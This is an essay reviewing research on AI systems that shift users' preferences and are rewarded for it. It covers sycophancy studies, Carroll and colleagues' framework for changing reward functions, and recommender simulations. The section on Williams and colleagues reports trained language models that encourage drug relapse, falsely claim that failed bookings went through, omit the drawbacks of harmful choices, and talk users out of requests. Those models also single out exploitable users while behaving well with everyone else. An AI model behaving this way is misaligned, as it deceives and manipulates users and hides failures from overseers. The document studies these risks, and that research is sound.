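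Threads, Meta's text-based social network, limits how long a user's request about their feed lasts. Meta's *Control Your Threads Feed With New Dear Algo Feature* (2026) explains that users make a request by writing a public post that begins "Dear Algo" and says what they want to see more or less of. A request works for up to three days, according to the head of Threads, quoted in Social Media Today. The limit suits one of Meta's examples, someone avoiding posts about a TV show until they have caught up, and it keeps an outdated request from distorting the feed for long. But someone who never wants to see posts about politics would have to repeat the request publicly about 120 times a year.

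## Learning from preferences that the system itself influences

Users' comments on a chatbot's answers depend partly on its earlier answers. Suppose a student at first wants help only with the wording of her messages to her landlord. After a month in which an assistant has written them all, she may no longer want to write any herself, and she approves of every message it produces. A developer who trains the model on her approval then rewards it for a habit it helped to create. The general worry goes like this:

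1. What a system shows or says affects what people later want from it.
2. Training rewards the system for giving people what they want.
3. Some wants are easier to satisfy than others, and training can credit an early output with approval that comes later.
4. Training can therefore reward a system for changing what people want.

A system can learn to influence people's requests without intending to. Training strengthens behaviour that has scored well, including behaviour that scored well because it changed what people asked for.

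### Whether outputs change what people want

The experiments with made-up predictions and selective shopping agents support the first step for ratings and purchases. Newer studies find similar effects with chatbots. Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*, asked people whether they would rather discuss a recent emotional experience with a person or an AI, then randomly assigned them to one or the other for a five-minute text chat. People rated the AI's support better than a person's only if they had chosen the AI. But talking to the AI made people more willing to choose an AI next time, whether or not they had originally chosen it. In a 28-day study of 981 people who chatted with an AI every day, preferences also shifted towards AI and away from humans, though only when the conversations turned personal.

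Some of this may be learning. A person who expected an AI to be useless at comforting them, and found it decent, has corrected a belief and may still want the same thing from a listener. The argument holds either way, because the system's output has changed the person's next request. But whether the person's beliefs or wants changed matters for deciding if anything has gone wrong.

Chatbots can also affect what people intend to do. In two experiments in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), people considered a conflict with someone else and got advice from either a sycophantic model, which flattered and agreed with them, or a non-sycophantic one. Those who got the sycophantic advice were 28% less willing to repair the conflict when they read a hypothetical chat and 10% less willing when they chatted live.

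### What training rewards

Methods that learn from follow-up messages usually take the user's satisfaction as their target. *UPSHIFT* (2026) explicitly assumes that a follow-up containing feedback is, on average, an attempt to make *R*, the satisfaction a user would get from a response, higher for the next response than for the last. This is a reasonable reading of a follow-up such as "shorter, and ask about the deposit". But *R* doesn't specify a time, although *UPSHIFT* acknowledges that a user's goals may change. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) criticises personalised assistants in general for treating the currently inferred preferences as a fixed target.

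People often approve of influence that may not benefit them. In the conflict experiments, participants rated the sycophantic model's answers as better, trusted it more and were more likely to return to it.

Data from real use also suggests this. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) analysed 1.5 million conversations with Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, looking for ones that could distort a user's beliefs or value judgements, or in which the user handed over decisions that depend on their values. Severe risks were rare. Even the most common, distorted beliefs, appeared in fewer than one conversation in a thousand. But in a separate set of conversations that users had rated, those with a moderate or severe risk got thumbs-up more often than average. Some users sent messages the AI had written for them and later regretted it, saying things like "it wasn't me". A thumbs-up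 given when the draft appeared would not record that regret. Sharma and colleagues note that the high ratings could also reflect a robust wish to defer, and the data doesn't show which explanation is right.

The weakest step in the argument is the claim that training rewards early outputs for approval that comes later. Much language model training scores one reply at a time, so it would not reward a reply for making the user easier to please next week. Training over whole conversations could, but only if the source of the scores can change. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026), a model trained over several turns with a simulated user still learned to exploit its reward model, with habits such as putting several questions in one reply. These habits could raise the score without anyone's preferences having to change.

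### A model in which the reward changes

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, made the problem precise. Reinforcement learning normally assumes a set of situations *s*, a set of actions *a*, a rule for how actions change the situation, and one fixed reward function. Their version adds *θ*, the person's cognitive state, which covers anything that affects how they evaluate an outcome, including preferences, beliefs and moods. An action can now change the person as well as the situation:

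*P*(*s*′, *θ*′ | *s*, *θ*, *a*)

and the reward for the same event depends on who judges it:

*R*(*s*, *a*, *s*′; *θ*)

In this framework, a system influences a person if the likely course of *θ* differs from what it would have been if the system had done nothing. An objective creates an incentive to influence if every optimal policy under that objective influences the person.

Take the student and her landlord, and suppose the assistant must pick one way of working and keep to it for two weeks. She starts in state *θ*₀, is in *θ*₁ after the first week and *θ*₂ after the second. Three ways to judge the fortnight are:

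- **Initial preferences:** *R*(week 1; *θ*₀) + *R*(week 2; *θ*₀)
- **Current preferences:** *R*(week 1; *θ*₀) + *R*(week 2; *θ*₁)
- **Final preferences:** *R*(week 1; *θ*₂) + *R*(week 2; *θ*₂)

At first she would give a week of having her own drafts corrected 6 points out of 10, a week of editing the assistant's drafts 5, and a week in which it writes and sends everything 1. Having her drafts corrected doesn't change her. After a week of editing the assistant's drafts she has come to like it and gives it 9. After a week of having everything done for her she gives that 10, and in both cases her new opinion lasts. (The numbers are invented.)

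| What the assistant does | Initial | Current | Final |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corrects her drafts | 6 + 6 = **12** | 6 + 6 = 12 | 6 + 6 = 12 |
| Writes drafts for her to edit | 5 + 5 = 10 | 5 + 9 = **14** | 9 + 9 = 18 |
| Writes and sends everything | 1 + 1 = 2 | 1 + 10 = 11 | 10 + 10 = **20** |

Each standard picks a different assistant, though all three use her own honest scores.

The result also depends on how many weeks are counted. By her current preferences, writing drafts earns 5 points in the first week and 9 in each later week, while doing everything earns 1 and then 10. The totals are equal after five weeks, and from the sixth week doing everything scores higher. Carroll and colleagues prove a general version for cases with two possible reward functions and a change that can't be undone. If the person's long-run average reward is higher after the change than it could be without it,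 a system that judges by current preferences will favour the change if it plans far enough ahead.

Planning less far ahead does not reliably solve the problem. Clickbait gets a click now but reduces the reader's trust later, so a recommender that plans only one step ahead will choose it, while one that plans further ahead may not.

### Which preferences should count

Carroll and colleagues give two reasons to doubt that the student's first opinion should win, even though the assistant had not yet influenced it. The first is lock-in. If she had started out wanting everything done for her, an assistant following this standard would keep her that way and override a later wish to manage her own affairs. The second is that satisfying someone's initial preferences can require influencing them. In a case adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man wants most of all to be a poet but will hate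 it once he becomes one. An assistant that judged by his initial preferences would push him into becoming a poet and keep him there.

They compare eight standards in all:

| Whose judgement counts | Main weakness |
|---|---|
| The person at each moment | Rewards shifting them towards wants that are easier to satisfy |
| The person at the end | Ignores every earlier objection |
| The person at the start | Locks preferences in, and can still call for influence |
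| The person as they would have become without the system | Gives up on helping them do better than that |
| The person at each moment, if the system leaves the natural course of their preferences unchanged | May leave the system almost nothing to do |
| The person now, looking one step ahead | Allows clickbait, and makes the system less capable |
| One version that the designer considers correct | Somebody has to choose the version |
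| Every version the person could become, each of which must find the system at least as good as inaction | Often only inaction passes |

A further example suggests that no formula will settle the matter. A recommender can show a man conspiracy theories or leave him alone. He now scores each showing at −100 and being left alone at 10, but once converted he would score them at 100 and −100. If each round is judged by the preferences he holds at the time, converting him totals −100 + 100 + 100 = 100 over three rounds and leaving him alone totals 30, so the recommender should convert him. The scores could be the same for a fitness app that nudges a tired woman on a sofa, who is glad of the nudges once she gets moving. A rule based only on the scores has to treat the two systems alike, even though most people would object to the first and plenty would welcome the second.

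A good enough model would probably contain whatever makes the cases different, but the missing information is largely about how the change came about and whether the person had a fair chance to resist it. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that their reward functions can't directly express a preference about how one's preferences should change.

### Experiments on trained systems

The first experiments, in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022), simulated recommender users who gradually adopt preferences that the available content satisfies well. Users with certain tastes also chose more predictably, so a recommender could get more engagement from them. One recommender maximised immediate engagement. Another used reinforcement learning to maximise long-run engagement, and drove users away from their original tastes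 into one narrow range of tastes.

The researchers then added a penalty. The new objective gave equal weight to engagement under users' actual preferences, their initial preferences, and the preferences they would have developed with random recommendations. This third set approximated how their preferences would have developed "naturally".

| Recommender | Engagement | By initial preferences | By "natural" preferences |
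|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate engagement | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Long-run engagement | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Long-run, with penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

The penalty worked, but it reduced engagement by about 30%, which would matter to a company that earns money from engagement. The researchers deliberately built the simulated environment with an incentive to shift preferences, so the simulation shows that the argument's conclusion can hold when its premises do. It can't show how often real users and platforms meet those conditions.

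Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, repeatedly trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open language model, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down from simulated users. Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds. Some of it did not involve changing what users wanted. When simulated users said they longed to take drugs again, the model learned to encourage this existing wish. When a booking tool failed, it learned to say the booking had gone through.

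Two results fit the argument more closely. Some users were unsure whether to try something harmful, such as smoking, and would be in a better mood afterwards if they did. The model learned to leave out the drawbacks, so more of these users tried it and rated the rest of the chat highly. In the booking task, the model could not fulfil the request, and it sometimes learned to talk users out of the trip because this scored better than admitting the error. For instance, it asked whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather.

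Adding ordinary safety training data did little to reduce the harmful encouragement, even when it made up as much as three quarters of the total. Using another model to remove harmful conversations from the training data stopped the lies about bookings but increased the subtler discouragement. When only 2% of users rewarded harmful encouragement, the model learned to recognise them and behaved well with everyone else, so an average over all users would hide the problem.

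These users were prompted language models, and Williams and colleagues call the set-up with undecided users unrealistic. Attempts to train over conversations of up to ten steps were too unstable to produce more harm than training over one or two steps. The later studies of real people supply much of the missing evidence for the first two premises, showing that chatbots shift what people choose and that people approve of some influence that may be bad for them. But none of those studies trained a model on the reactions of the people it influenced and then measured whether what they wanted had shifted further, so the full chain remains an inference for real users, though a fairly short one.

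### Three proposed answers

The most concrete proposal is to penalise preference shifts, as in the simulated recommender, but this treats all change as suspect. A tutor, for example, has arguably failed if a student's tastes in books haven't changed at all. The baseline is also hard to defend, because people's tastes don't naturally develop through a feed of random items, and it is unclear what the equivalent would be for a chatbot. Carroll and colleagues present the penalty as a cautious default that flags shifts for a closer look, and it seems useful for that purpose.

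A second approach allows preferences to change if the person endorses the change on reflection. Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, describe preferences as having layers, from momentary wants through practical goals and a sense of identity to lasting values. The student may want to be spared a tedious message tonight and also want to be someone who handles her own affairs. Kanwal and Tran propose that developers govern how preferences develop, so that the changes stay coherent, well informed and free of manipulation, and the person can endorse them.

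When a system can change what a person wants, it is hard to decide when to ask whether she approves of the change. Carroll and colleagues imagine a woman who asks an assistant to help her eat healthily. The assistant learns that soothing her worries about health satisfies her more than encouraging her does, and in the end she eats fast food contentedly and endorses the influence. Her approval afterwards is therefore not enough to justify the influence. But if she has to approve every change in advance, her earlier preferences can block even changes that would come from learning something new. Asking what she would want if she were fully informed avoids both problems in principle, but nobody can observe those answers, and the system that estimates them may also have influenced the evidence.

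Tan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, would stop using the individual's preferences as the target. They accept that informed preferences can handle changes that come from learning. But when a person's values themselves change, through drift or by choice, neither the old nor the new ones are better informed, so preferences alone can't decide between them. They would instead align a system with norms suited to its role. A good assistant would not presume to know what the person values, would help with hard choices without pretending that one option is best, and would let the person's values grow without manipulating them. It would still learn that this student likes short messages, but her approval would no longer define success.

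They argue that existing practice is closer to this than its usual description suggests. Paid evaluators mostly judge whether an answer is helpful or harmless, and rarely say what they would like for themselves. That also gives the approach a practical advantage, since a model with no information about an individual evaluator can't tailor its influence to that person.

The objection is that "without manipulating" still requires a line between legitimate and illegitimate influence, which the formal standards failed to draw. Tan and colleagues leave the content of the norms to negotiation among the people affected. I expect those people to agree on whether an assistant may lie about a booking much sooner than on how much of a student's correspondence it should take over. Still, people judge teachers and doctors by such standards without a complete theory of them. A norm can also take account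 of how a change came about, which the fitness app and conspiracy theory examples showed to be essential.

The same paper also suggests a more technical way to remove the incentive itself. A system that adds up its rewards across all the instructions it receives has a reason to steer users towards easy instructions. A system could instead rank outcomes only within a given sequence of instructions and treat different sequences as incomparable. It would then try to do each task well without favouring one task over another. It remains unclear how to train a large model to have such preferences.

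### Are critiques safer than ratings?

A written critique can reveal that the system influenced a user's preference when a rating would not. Suppose the booking assistant talks someone out of a trip. A thumbs-up would record only that the user was satisfied. If the user writes "Fine, leave it, I didn't know the weather would be that bad", a reviewer can see that they dropped the request because of something the assistant said, and can look up the forecast to check it. Similarly, a developer learns much more about the student's approval from "just send them, I never read them anyway" than from five stars. Reasons also provide more information for filtering conversations out of training.

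This protection depends on where the reasons came from. A user who has absorbed the assistant's argument will repeat it sincerely, and the critique will look like independent support for it. The risk is greater when the system suggests the critiques. Suppose 20 in 100 users would ask for a friendlier message unprompted, but 50 do when the screen shows a "friendlier" button. Thirty of the 50 requests depend on the button. Some of those 30 users may have discovered a wish they already had. But if the developer trains on all 50 requests and uses the same data to decide which buttons to show, the system will partly learn from its own suggestions. A developer can at least measure this influence by hiding the button from a random share of users and recording whether the user or the assistant used each word first.

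Unlike ratings, critiques can also reward a model for making people less inclined to complain, if training treats the absence of complaints as success. The model could do this by lowering people's expectations or by phrasing its answers so confidently that they don't argue. Such training would count the student who has stopped reading her messages as a success, because she sends no critiques.

Williams and colleagues trained their models only on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, so their results don't show whether critiques would have done better. Their set-up could test this if the same simulated users gave written reasons instead, one group in their own words and another by choosing from a list the model proposes. The experimenters would then count how often each trained model talks users out of a booking it can't make.
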